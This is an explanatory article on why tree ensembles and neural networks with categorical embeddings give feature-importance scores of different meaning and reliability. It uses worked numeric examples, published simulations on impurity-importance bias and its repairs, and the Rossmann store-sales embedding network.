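# Feature importance in neural networks with categorical embeddings, compared with tree ensembles

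## What feature importance means for a tree ensemble and for a neural network

Feature importance is a score, or a ranking based on scores, for how much each input of a predictive model matters. Analysts use it to decide which data to keep collecting, to check that a model does not rely on something it should ignore, and sometimes to learn about the process behind the data. The inputs here are variables stored as columns of a table, such as a retailer's daily sales record with one row per shop and day. Many of these variables are categorical, meaning that their values are names (a shop, a state, a weekday) rather than quantities.

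Software that fits decision trees ranks features by importance almost as a by-product of training. Neural networks come with no such ranking because they turn a row of data into a prediction differently.

### Trees, forests and boosting

Six invented rows are enough to grow a tree.

| State | Promotion | Sales (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | yes | 12 |
| Bavaria | no | 6 |
| Berlin | yes | 9 |
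| Berlin | no | 6 |
| Hesse | yes | 9 |
| Hesse | no | 6 |

A decision tree sorts rows into groups and predicts, for each row, the average outcome of its group. Before any sorting, the average is 8 and the squared differences from it add up to 30. The training algorithm tries every way of cutting each variable's values in two and keeps the cut that lowers this total the most. Cutting on promotion gives groups that average 10 and 6 and lowers the total by 24, to 6. The best cut on state, Bavaria against the rest, would lower it by only 3, so the algorithm cuts on promotion first. It then repeats the search inside each group. Among the promotion days, it separates Bavaria from the other two states, which removes the remaining 6.

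Adding up the falls for each variable gives 24 for promotion and 6 for state. These totals are essentially the impurity importance that tree software reports.

A single deep tree fits the noise in its training data. *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (Guo and Berkhahn, 2016) describes the two usual remedies. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random resample of the rows, considers only a random subset of the variables at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another and sums their predictions. When the loss is squared error, each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. In both methods every split still uses one named variable, so importance can be tallied by variable as it is for a single tree.

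### Networks, weights and gradients

A feed-forward neural network passes the row through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The next layer does the same with the results. In a dense layer, every unit receives every number from the previous layer.

The weights start out random. The training algorithm computes a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the prediction error changes as that weight changes, and then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It updates all the weights together and repeats this thousands of times.

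### Turning a category into numbers

A unit in a neural network cannot multiply "Bavaria" by a weight, so the modeler has to choose a numeric encoding for the state variable. The table below shows the four common encodings, with invented values in the last column.

| State | Label | One-hot | Dummy | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.9, −0.4 |
| Berlin | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
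| Hesse | 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −0.2, 0.2 |

Label coding assigns each category a number, which imposes an order and spacing that the categories don't have. Guo and Berkhahn point out that if red, blue and yellow are coded as 1, 2 and 3, blue becomes the average of red and yellow. A tree can partly correct for this by splitting on the same column several times, but a single weight on the column cannot.

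One-hot coding gives each category its own 0/1 column and so its own weight. It becomes computationally demanding when a variable has thousands of categories, and it treats every pair of categories as equally different. Dummy coding drops one of the columns, so the omitted category (Bavaria here) is coded as all zeros and becomes the reference for the others.

An embedding represents each category as a short list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the network's weights. It is equivalent to a linear layer on top of one-hot columns. Berlin and Hesse have identical sales in the six rows, so their embeddings can end up close together. The individual entries have no meaning on their own. Guo and Berkhahn used lengths from one to one less than the number of categories, so three states would get at most two entries each. Every code except the label code can turn one variable into several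 numbers, and scores computed for each number must be combined before "state" can be compared with "promotion".

### Three quantities under one name

People use "importance" for at least three different things. They often coincide, which is probably why the confusion lasts.

Model reliance measures how much one trained model depends on a variable, whether or not the model predicts well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines it as the model's expected loss after scrambling the variable, divided by its ordinary loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. This measure is useful for auditing a deployed credit model's use of a sensitive column.

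**How much information does the variable hold about the outcome?** This question is about the data, and the model is only a tool for answering it. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a variable that is informative by itself and one that adds information when all the others are already known. Neither property implies the other. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ, neither toss alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it. Conversely, a noisy copy of a good predictor is informative by itself but adds nothing once the original is known. In the paper's medical example, a doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, and separately whether a particular test is still necessary given the rest.

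A model's reliance on a feature can suggest how much information the feature carries about the target, but only under extra assumptions. *xplainfi* (2026), which documents a software package for computing importance scores, warns that loss-based scores measure reliance under a particular intervention (shuffling, resampling or refitting), which is not equivalent to statistical dependence.

Local attribution estimates how much each variable moved a single prediction, whereas global importance gives each variable one score for the whole model or data set. The gradient of the prediction with respect to an input doesn't measure that input's contribution, because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the input. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) illustrates the difference with simulated data in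 which one variable averages 2 and enters the outcome with a coefficient of 1. Its gradient is close to 1 in every row, but its contribution depends on the row's value and on the baseline, which is the reference point the value is compared with. The variable contributes 2 on average when the baseline is zero and nothing on average when the baseline is its own mean.

An attribution also doesn't predict what would happen if someone changed the variable in the world. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and analysts rarely state the assumptions about how the data arose that a causal interpretation requires.

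### Two identical columns

Suppose a retailer's table records floor area in two identical columns, A and B, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and sales equal floor area exactly. All four models below then predict every row without error.

| Model | Error after shuffling A | Error after shuffling B | Share of A where A = B = 3 | Share of B where A = B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
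| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| ½A + ½B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2A − B | 8 | 2 | 6 | −3 |

Each share is the weight times the distance from the average, which *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives as one of two Shapley-based attributions for a linear model. Reliance and attribution change from line to line, but the information in the columns stays the same. Either column alone predicts sales perfectly, and neither adds anything to the other, so retraining without A would not make the predictions worse. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) notes that this is the general weakness of the drop-and-retrain approach, since strongly correlated columns can replace each other and all of them score near zero.

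Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance on a variable among all models of a given class that predict nearly as well as a reference model. This range can be computed for linear models, but they left computing it for neural networks as an open problem.

A variable with no information about the outcome can also score high. Ewald and colleagues consider an outcome unrelated to either of two identical columns, each with variance 1, and the model x1 − x2. The model always predicts zero, the best possible prediction, and its squared error is 1. Shuffling x1 stops the two terms from cancelling and raises the error to 3, so the shuffling importance is 2. A similar model arose in their simulation, where a fitted linear model with a test R² above 0.99 contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 for two near-copies unrelated to the outcome.

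Researchers disagree about how a score should treat duplicate variables. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) argues that if a measure is meant to explain the data, adding a near-copy of a variable should not change that variable's score. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on four variables, leaving out body mass index. An attribution faithful to the model gave body mass index zero, while one faithful to the data gave it credit because it correlates with variables the model used. In a loan example, the model-faithful version pointed applicants to changes that lowered their predicted risk of default much faster. In a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that drove a drug response, the data-faithful version found more of them. Their position seems more useful, since a loan applicant wants to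 change the model's prediction and a biologist wants to find the genes behind the response.

### Why a network has no tally

The tally in the six-row tree worked because each split used one variable and lowered the error by a known amount. *AutoGluon-Tabular* (Erickson, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) describes a library that builds models automatically. The paper contrasts splits on a single variable with a dense layer, which "linearly blends all variables together". The library's neural network first gives each categorical variable a separate embedding. It then joins the embeddings and the numerical columns into one long vector, and only then blends the variables.

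A unit in the first dense layer might compute 0.7 × promotion − 1.2 × (first entry for state) + 0.4 × (second entry for state). If its output helps to lower the error, the credit does not belong to any single column. Adding up the weights on promotion is also a poor measure of its importance. Two units may each give promotion a weight of 5 while the next layer subtracts one from the other, so promotion has large weights but no effect. The training history does not show how to divide the credit either, because each step changed all the weights at once.

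An experiment in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) makes the difference visible. The researchers rotated tables of numerical variables at random, so that every new column was a mixture of the old ones. The accuracy of a ResNet, a plain network with shortcut connections, hardly moved. The tree models lost so much that the networks overtook them. Trees depend on the original columns, and training a plain dense network is indifferent to them. An embedding layer breaks this indifference, though only up to the point where the blending starts. (The title has aged: *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports a neural network model for tables that advanced the performance frontier on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets where the main tree libraries also compete.)

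Applying the same attribution method to a tree ensemble and a neural network does not make their feature rankings agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared Shapley-based (SHAP) rankings between classifiers that gave the same prediction, on 24 data sets. The rank correlation fell below 0.5 in more than a third of the comparisons, and pairs from different families, such as trees and linear models, agreed less than pairs from the same family. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper is a single-author preprint and treats predictions as the same when their yes/no outputs match, even if the underlying probabilities differ, but the direction is what one would expect from the duplicate columns.

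### The tree's ranking can be wrong too

A neural network has no importance scores to read off. A forest fitted to the same table does provide a ranking, but that ranking is an estimate that depends on how the trees grew. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), a study of the theory behind these scores, gives an example with one variable that determines the outcome perfectly and another that is a slightly noisy copy of it. If the algorithm compares both at every split, it always chooses the perfect variable, and the copy scores exactly zero even though it is relevant. If the algorithm picks split variables purely at random, the two scores are nearly equal.

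Adding copies of the best variable can also lower its importance score. In the same work's seven-segment display example, the task is to identify the digit from the segments that are lit. The most important segment is the one that lights up only for 0, 2, 6 and 8. Adding five or more copies of that column made its score the lowest of the seven, although it was as informative as before. On small samples, impurity scores also favour variables with many categories, which matters a lot for a column like shop number.

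A forest that predicts well can still give different importance rankings under different methods. Ewald and colleagues fitted one to 731 days of bike rentals, with a test R² of 0.90, and scored each of its 12 variables by shuffling the variable's column and by refitting the forest without it. Both methods put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data in the top six, but in different orders. Refitting credits a variable only with what it adds to the others, so a variable that ranks high under shuffling may do so only because it shares information with other variables.

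## Tree importance on five predictors unrelated to the outcome

Nobody knows the true ranking of the variables behind the bike rentals, so we can't tell whether shuffling or refitting ordered them better. The true ranking is known in a simulation, because whoever writes it decides which variables matter. The best-known such simulation for tree ensembles has five predictors, all unrelated to the outcome, so all five should score about zero. Impurity importance, the default score in most tree software, puts all five above zero and tends to rank them by how many distinct values they take.

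### The formula and a small tree

Impurity measures how mixed the outcomes in a group of rows are. For a numerical outcome, it is the variance, which is the sum of squared differences from the mean, as in the six-row sales example, divided by the number of rows. For a yes/no outcome, it is usually Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" rows. Gini impurity is 0 when all rows have the same outcome and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

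Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, write the fall in impurity at one split as

fall = w(m) × H(m) − w(l) × H(l) − w(r) × H(r)

Here m is the group of rows (the node) that the split divides, and l and r are the two groups it produces. H is the impurity of a group, and w is the share of all training rows in it. As in the sales example, a variable's importance in one tree is the sum of these falls over all the splits that use it. Its importance in a forest is the average over the trees.

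The next table shows whether a shop sold out of bread on ten invented days.

| Weekday | With promotion | Without promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | no | no |
| Tuesday | yes | no |
| Wednesday | yes | no |
| Thursday | yes | no |
| Friday | yes | yes |

Half the answers are "yes", so the impurity at the top of the tree is 0.5. Cutting on promotion gives one group with four "yes" days out of five and another with one out of five. Each group has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the cut lowers impurity by 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. The best cut on weekday, which separates either Monday or Friday from the other days, would lower it by only 0.125, so the algorithm cuts on promotion. It then separates Monday from the other promotion days, and Friday from the other days without a promotion. Each of these cuts removes all the impurity in its half of the rows, which adds 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 to the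 importance of weekday. The final importance is 0.18 for promotion and 0.32 for weekday.

The two scores add up to 0.5, the impurity the tree started with. This happens whenever a tree grows until every final group, or leaf, is pure, whether or not the variables are related to the outcome.

Impurity importance needs no extra model runs because the algorithm already calculates the decrease in impurity for every candidate split to pick the best one. Keeping a running total takes one addition per chosen split. For each variable, shuffling requires a new set of predictions, and dropping and retraining requires a new model.

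### Five columns of noise

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl and colleagues (2007) generated 120 rows with one normally distributed predictor and four categorical predictors with 2, 4, 10 and 20 equally likely categories. The outcome took one of two values with equal probability, independent of the predictors. They repeated this 1,000 times, grew random forests with the standard R package, and compared three scores for each variable: how often the trees split on it, its impurity importance, and the accuracy lost after shuffling its values.

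Split counts and impurity importance were both biased towards the continuous variable and the categorical variables with many categories, and the bias was stronger for impurity importance. The shuffling scores averaged about zero, as they should for predictors unrelated to the outcome. But they varied most for the 20-category variable, so it could look important by chance in any single run.

Strobl and colleagues then gave the two-category variable a real effect, so that the chance of a "yes" was 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other. Impurity importance still did not distinguish it from the four noise variables. The shuffling score ranked it first in about 96% of runs. With a weak effect (0.45 against 0.55), that rate dropped to 23%, hardly better than picking one of the five variables at random.

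The problem remained when Zhou and Hooker repeated the design with more data, using 1,000 rows, 100 repetitions, and forests of 100 trees at most five levels deep. Because scikit-learn, the Python library they used, does not accept categories directly, they converted each categorical variable into dummy columns and summed the columns' scores. All five variables scored above zero, and categorical variables with more categories scored higher. The 20-category variable scored above the continuous one when the outcome was a coin flip, but the continuous variable usually came first when the outcome was normally distributed. When they coded the categories as ordered integers instead, the continuous variable always came first, because integer codes allow fewer cuts than dummy columns do. A tree ranking therefore depends partly on how the analyst encoded the categories.

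They also measured how strong a real effect has to be before the ranking shows it. For a yes/no outcome, the two-category variable ranked first on average only when its correlation with the outcome exceeded 0.2. For a numerical outcome with noise of standard deviation 1, its coefficient had to exceed 0.6.

The same thing happens with real data. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to US census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Standard impurity importance ranked the random column third out of 14 variables, and also put the census sampling weight, the number of people each row represents, in the top three. In a housing data set made up almost entirely of continuous variables, the standard ranking was mostly sensible. Strobl and colleagues likewise note that the bias does not distort variable selection when all predictors are continuous or all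 have the same number of categories, but most business tables mix continuous and categorical predictors.

### Why noise looks predictive

In a simple example, each of 100 rows has a coin flip as its outcome and is assigned at random to one of K categories. The expected Gini impurity of a group of m coin flips is 0.5 × (1 − 1/m), which is below 0.5 because the share of heads differs from one half by chance. For all 100 rows, that is 0.5 × (1 − 1/100). After splitting the rows by category and weighting each category by its size, the expected impurity is 0.5 × (1 − K/100). The split therefore reduces expected impurity by 0.5 × (K − 1)/100, or 2 × 0.25 × (K − 1)/100, where 0.25 is the variance of a coin flip.

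| Categories | Expected fall in Gini impurity from pure noise |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.495 |

The last row describes an ID column, which, like a continuous variable, has a different value in every row. Separating all its values removes all the impurity, since a group of one row is always pure. This helps explain why forests favour ID variables in advertising data.

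*Understanding Random Forests* gives the corresponding result for entropy, another impurity measure. The information that an irrelevant variable appears to hold is proportional to K − 1 and inversely proportional to the number of rows in the node. Estimates are therefore worst in small nodes, which make up most of a deep tree. The importance formula weights each node by its share of the rows, but this does not fix the problem. In a node of 20 rows, a two-category noise variable lowers the impurity by 0.5 × 1/20 = 0.025 on average, five times as much as at the top of the tree. The node holds a fifth of the rows, so the split adds 0.005 to the score, as much as a split at the top.

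Every split on noise thus adds about the same amount of importance wherever it occurs, so the total grows with the number of splits. If the cuts ignore the outcome, a tree with L leaves removes about 0.5 × (L − 1)/n of impurity from n rows by chance. A tree with five levels has up to 32 leaves, so it removes up to about 0.016 for 1,000 rows. Trees that search for the best cut remove more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove a general upper bound in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*. If the noise variables are independent of each other and of the relevant ones, their expected total importance is at most proportional to d × log(n × p)/m, where d is the depth of the tree, p is the number of variables and m is the size of the smallest leaf.

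Strobl and colleagues attribute this to how trees search for the best cut. A variable with two categories can be cut in one way, one with four in seven ways, and one with 20 in 524,287 ways. The best of many random cuts is likely to look good, just as one of many statistical tests is likely to come out significant. For the variable with 20 categories, software can sort the categories by their average outcome and check only 19 cuts, but it finds the same best cut.

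*Understanding Random Forests* disputes that the search for the best split is the main cause. It reports results for the same five predictors from forests whose trees chose their splitting variables at random, without any search. The order hardly changed, and the continuous and 20-category variables scored nearly three times as high as the two-category one. The thesis therefore argues that searching worsens a bias that is already there. It describes this chapter as exploratory, but the results from the random trees are hard to explain any other way. In another test, the two-category variable had a mild effect (0.4 against 0.6). Random trees with a single split scored it nearly six times as high as the noise variables, but deeper trees hid its effect again.

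Strobl and colleagues found that the way forests sample rows is another source of error. A forest normally gives each tree a bootstrap sample, which is as large as the original and drawn with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. The duplicates exaggerate chance differences between categories. By the arithmetic above, resampling adds about as much random variation as the original sample already had, which roughly doubles the spurious fall.

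### Correlated variables

Small samples can distort the ranking, and so can a strong variable that hides a weaker one carrying the same information, as the perfect predictor hid its noisy copy. How much it hides depends on how many randomly chosen variables each split compares. *Understanding Random Forests* varies this number in its seven-segment display example, where each segment is a variable. With one segment per split, the strongest segment scores 0.66 and the weakest 0.22. When every split compares all seven, the scores are 0.84 and 0.12, and two pairs of segments ranked in between have swapped places. The total stays at 3.32, which is the information needed to identify one digit out of ten. All seven variables have two categories, so differences in cardinality cannot explain the change. Analysts usually tune this setting for accuracy, which also changes the ranking.

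Correlation can also raise a variable's importance score. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that trees are more likely to split on correlated predictors. When a predictor that affects the outcome is missing from the random subset at a split, the tree can use a correlated one that has no effect of its own.

A variable with more categories can score lower than one with fewer. Suppose one variable takes three values, another takes two, and each determines the outcome completely. In trees that cut at random places, the three-valued variable scores 0.375 and the two-valued variable scores 0.541. Half the random cuts on the three-valued variable fall in the wrong place, and the other variable often then completes the separation of the outcomes. In trees that search for the best cut, the two variables score equally.

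### Repairs and what they cost

The easiest fix is to stop the trees early. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 rows with 50 variables. The first variable had two possible values, the second three, and so on, and five of the first ten affected a yes/no outcome. They scored each importance measure by AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen relevant variable outranks a randomly chosen noise variable. With fully grown trees, standard impurity importance scored 0.12, far worse than guessing. Requiring at least 100 rows in each leaf raised that to 0.63. However, some real effects only appear in deep trees, and random forests usually predict best when the trees are deep.

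Each tree in a forest leaves out about a third of the rows, called its out-of-bag rows, which can serve as a test set, so no other rows need to be held out. Recalculating the impurity of each group on these rows hardly helps, though, and Li and colleagues measured an AUC of only 0.18 for this method. The group averages also differ by chance in the out-of-bag rows, so the fall in impurity is nearly always positive again.

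A fix that works is to keep the tree's predictions from the training data and compare them with fresh outcomes. Li and colleagues show that impurity importance can be computed by multiplying each row's outcome by the amount that splits on the variable moved the tree's prediction, then averaging over rows. In the bread example, the cut on promotion moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 on promotion days and to 0.2 on the other days. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the average is (4 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.3)/10 = 0.09. Gini impurity is twice the variance of such an outcome, so doubling 0.09 gives the earlier 0.18. Li and colleagues' score, MDI-oob, takes the same average over the out-of-bag rows. Shifts that came from chance are unrelated to the fresh outcomes, so their products cancel out.

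Zhou and Hooker reach a similar result by changing the Gini formula. They multiply each outcome's training share in a group by its out-of-bag share, where the original formula squares the training share. They prove that a variable independent of the outcome in every region of the data then has an expected score of zero. Individual scores still vary around zero, and vary more for variables with many categories. In the census data, the random column's score fell to about zero and the sampling weight fell to last place.

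These corrections take little computing time. MDI-oob took about 3.8 seconds per run in plain Python, while scikit-learn's compiled code took 1.4 seconds to build the forest. The corrections don't change the forest itself, so any splits on noise remain. Li and colleagues leave correlated variables as an open question.

Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. An early version added fake columns with the same structure as the real ones but no information about the outcome, and used their scores as the estimate. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, made this almost as fast to compute as the standard score. The R package ranger includes their version.

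Strobl and colleagues preferred to change how the trees grow. Their forest, cforest, chooses the splitting variable with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. This removed the bias only when each tree was also grown on a sample drawn without replacement. Fixing the splits also improved the predictions. With the strong effect in the five-predictor design, cforest misclassified 34% of new rows and the standard forest 40%; the lowest possible error rate was 30%. But cforest was slower, taking 4.82 seconds on a genetic data set of 876 rows, compared with 0.18 seconds for the standard forest.

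The next table compares the repairs in two tests, both with a yes/no outcome. Zhou and Hooker grew trees ten levels deep on ten variables, including one weakly informative binary variable. The middle column gives that variable's average rank over 100 repetitions. The last column gives the AUCs that Li and colleagues found with fully grown trees, averaged over 40 repetitions.

| Score | Average rank of the informative variable (1 is best) | AUC, 50 variables |
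|---|---|---|
| Standard impurity importance | 10.00 | 0.12 |
| Mixed training and out-of-bag Gini | 1.69 | 0.72 |
| MDI-oob | not tested | 0.76 |
| Bias subtraction (ranger) | 1.93 | 0.56 |
| cforest | 1.88 | 0.65 |

The standard score ranked the only informative variable last in every repetition. All the repairs do far better, and the differences between them are smaller and depend on the test. None can find a signal that is too weak for the data. When Li and colleagues used a numerical outcome with 100 times as much noise variance as signal variance, no method in the 50-variable test scored above 0.54 with fully grown trees, or above 0.58 with at least 100 rows in each leaf.

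Boosted trees have the same weakness. *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection* (Adler and Painsky, 2021) adapted the five-predictor design to 6,000 rows and to variables with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. When the outcome was a coin flip, the two variables with the most categories received almost 90% of the total importance in ordinary gradient boosting and in the LightGBM package. The bias was milder in the CatBoost package.

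Their fix, cross-validated boosting, divides the rows at each node into five parts. It finds each variable's best split on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this so that each part is used once for testing. It then splits the node on the variable that does best on the held-out parts, or stops the branch if no variable does better than leaving the node unsplit. In the coin-flip case, all five variables had zero importance. When the ten-category variable had a real effect, it received 99.5% of the importance, compared with 91% in CatBoost, 42% in LightGBM and 37% in ordinary boosting.

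Adler and Painsky also tried cross-validated boosting on records of which Amazon employees should have access to which resources. The resource ID has 7,518 categories in about 33,000 rows, and the other packages rated it highly. Cross-validated boosting did not, and ordinary boosting and LightGBM predicted better without the column. The drawbacks of the method are that it searches repeatedly at every node, in code they describe as unoptimised, and that it is sometimes less accurate. It had the lowest error on one of ten real data sets, and on three others its error was about a sixth higher than the best.

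The newest of these proposals, from October 2026, applies to SHAP, which divides each prediction among the variables. SHAP scores for trees have some of the same bias, and in the 50-variable test with fully grown trees they reached an AUC of only 0.55. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trees fixed and calculates how far each attribution could move if a few rows with unknown outcomes were added to the leaves. In a leaf with 20 "yes" rows out of 60, one extra row barely changes the share of "yes" rows, which would be between 20/61 and 21/61. In a leaf with two "yes" rows out of two, the share could drop to 2/3. Each attribution becomes a range, and the cautious score averages the end of each range closest to zero. This lowers scores most for variables that get their importance from tiny leaves.

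On the five-predictor design, where only the two-category variable is informative, this lowered the scores of the uninformative variables with many categories. In a 50-variable test like the one above, but with 2,000 rows, the AUC rose only from 0.82 for ordinary SHAP to 0.83, averaged over five repetitions, which could easily be chance. A version of SHAP that uses out-of-bag rows reached 0.85. Zhu and colleagues do not claim to remove the bias completely. Their score needs no retraining or held-out data, but it only measures whether an attribution is stable, and a stable attribution can still fail on new rows.

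## The Rossmann store-sales network: where a category's influence is stored

An ID column can rank high in a tree model's feature importance because it offers so many possible splits, as the resource ID did in Adler and Painsky's employee records. In a neural network with embeddings, the column instead affects the prediction through thousands of weights. The network that Guo and Berkhahn built to predict sales at Rossmann, a German drugstore chain, is small enough to trace from input to output.

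Rossmann released about two and a half years of daily sales from 1,115 stores, 1,017,210 records in all, for a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction competitions. Guo and Berkhahn finished third. For their 2016 paper, they compared methods on a reduced version of the data with seven variables. One of these, the German state, was missing from Rossmann's files, and a contestant worked it out by matching the days each store opened against the states' holiday calendars.

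### One row through the network

Each variable has its own embedding table. Guo and Berkhahn chose the embedding lengths by experiment, usually starting from a rough guess at how many aspects a category might have.

| Variable | Categories | Embedding length | Weights in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 1,115 | 10 | 11,150 |
| Day of the week | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| Day of the month | 31 | 10 | 310 |
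| Month | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Year | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Promotion | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| State | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| All | 1,182 | 41 | 11,654 |

To predict sales for store 523 on Friday 17 April 2015, with a promotion on and assuming the store is in Hesse, the software copies the ten numbers in row 523 of the store table and one row from each of the other six tables. Joined end to end, these rows make a vector of 41 numbers. Each of 1,000 units computes a weighted sum of all 41 numbers, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero. The 1,000 results go to 500 units of the same kind, and a single output unit computes a weighted sum of their results and maps it to the range from 0 to 1.

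That output is on a logarithmic scale because daily sales span four orders of magnitude. To convert an output of 0.8 into a sales forecast, raise the largest sales figure in the data to the power 0.8. If that figure were 40,000 euros, the forecast would be about 4,800 euros. Adding a fixed amount to the output multiplies the forecast by a fixed factor, so an importance score computed on the output measures proportional changes in sales rather than changes in euros.

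The store table holds 11,150 weights, of which this row uses ten. The first dense layer multiplies those ten numbers by 10,000 weights, ten for each of its 1,000 units. All stores share these 10,000 weights. Another 500,000 weights connect the two dense layers, and 500 connect the second to the output. These later weights come after the variables are blended, so none belongs to a particular variable. Leaving out the constants, they make up about 90% of the network's 553,154 weights.

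### The embedding layer as a linear layer

An embedding layer is equivalent to a linear layer on one-hot columns. The comparison of encodings used invented state embeddings of (0.9, −0.4) for Bavaria, (−0.3, 0.2) for Berlin and (−0.2, 0.2) for Hesse, and the one-hot code 0, 1, 0 for Berlin. Given that code, a linear layer with these embeddings as its weights computes 0 × 0.9 + 1 × (−0.3) + 0 × (−0.2) = −0.3 for its first output and 0 × (−0.4) + 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.2 for its second, which together are Berlin's embedding. The zeros remove the other states' embeddings, so the software can skip the multiplication and copy Berlin's directly.

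During training, a sales record for store 523 produces a gradient for row 523 of the store embedding table and none for the other 1,114 rows.

The extra embedding layer restricts what the network can express. If the one-hot columns fed directly into the first dense layer, store alone would need 1,115 × 1,000 = 1,115,000 weights, and each store could affect the 1,000 units in its own way. The embedding version needs only 11,150 + 10,000 = 21,150, because each store's effect on the units has to be a linear combination of the same ten patterns.

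Guo and Berkhahn also tried replacing the embeddings with an ordinary dense layer of 41 units on top of all the one-hot columns. This network did worse than one with no extra layer. Each of the 41 units draws on all seven variables, so none of them represents store alone, as the ten entries of its embedding do.

### Why no entry or weight is an importance

The size of the store feature's embedding entries, or of the weights attached to them, does not measure the feature's importance, because many different combinations of entries and weights produce exactly the same predictions.

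Suppose the store embedding had only two entries, and one store's entries were (2, 1). If a unit in the first dense layer has weights 3 and −1 for these entries, they contribute 6 and −1 to its sum, a total of 5. If we then replace every store's first entry with the sum of its two entries and change the unit's weights to 3 and −4, this store's entries become (3, 1) and contribute 9 and −4, which is still a total of 5. The total also stays the same for a store with entries (−1, 2), at −3 − 2 = −5 before the change and 3 − 8 = −5 after it.

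The change multiplies every embedding by [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and the unit's weights by the inverse of that matrix. Other invertible matrices give other equivalent embeddings and weights for the same store and unit.

| Version | Entries | Weights | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 3, −1 | 6, −1 | 5 |
| Rescaled | 20, 0.1 | 0.3, −10 | 6, −1 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3, 1 | 3, −4 | 9, −4 | 5 |
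| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71, 2.12 | 2.83, 1.41 | 2, 3 | 5 |

Rescaling shows that the size of an entry or a weight means nothing by itself. Mixing and rotating show that the product of the two also means nothing by itself, since the entry that seemed to account for nearly all of the category's influence in the original accounts for less than half of it after the rotation.

For the full network, let e be a store's ten entries, W the 1,000 units' weights for those entries, and M any 10 × 10 matrix that has an inverse M⁻¹. Replace every store's e with M e, and W with W M⁻¹. The units then receive

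(W M⁻¹)(M e) = W (M⁻¹ M) e = W e

which is what they received before. Every later layer gets the same inputs, so the forecast is unchanged for every store on every day. The matrix M has 100 numbers that anyone can choose freely, and the seven embedding tables together allow 313.

Guo and Berkhahn averaged the Rossmann forecasts of five networks because a single network's forecasts varied notably. Averaging the networks' store embeddings entry by entry would not make sense, because the third entry in one network, for example, doesn't necessarily correspond to the third entry in another.

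The total is 5 in every version in the table, so the whole variable can be scored even though a single entry cannot. The score has to add the contributions before taking absolute values. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) proposes a score of this kind for models that add up one function per column. It sums the contributions of a group's columns within each row, then takes the absolute value and averages over rows. In the example this gives 5 for every version, while taking absolute values first would give 7 for the original and 13 for the mixed version.

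Even a store's total contribution depends on which point is treated as zero. Adding 5 to the first entry of every store in the original version and lowering the unit's constant by 3 × 5 = 15 leaves the unit's sum unchanged, but the store (2, 1) now contributes 20 instead of 5. Only the difference between two stores' contributions is fixed, and between (2, 1) and (−1, 2) it is 10 before and after the shift. For the same reason, attribution methods that compare an embedding with a baseline give different totals for different baselines.

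### How far this freedom extends

Researchers who study language models make the same argument about word embeddings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) concludes that it makes no sense to analyse single dimensions of a word embedding, though it can make sense to look for directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, treat the freedom to choose M as a statistical problem because it means the entries of two fitted models can't be compared. Penalising large weights during training is a common remedy, but they point out that it only narrows the choice of M to rotations. The rotated version in the table shows that a rotation is enough to change every contribution. To fix this, they hold some of the vectors at preset values, which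 makes the entries comparable between fits but doesn't make any of them meaningful.

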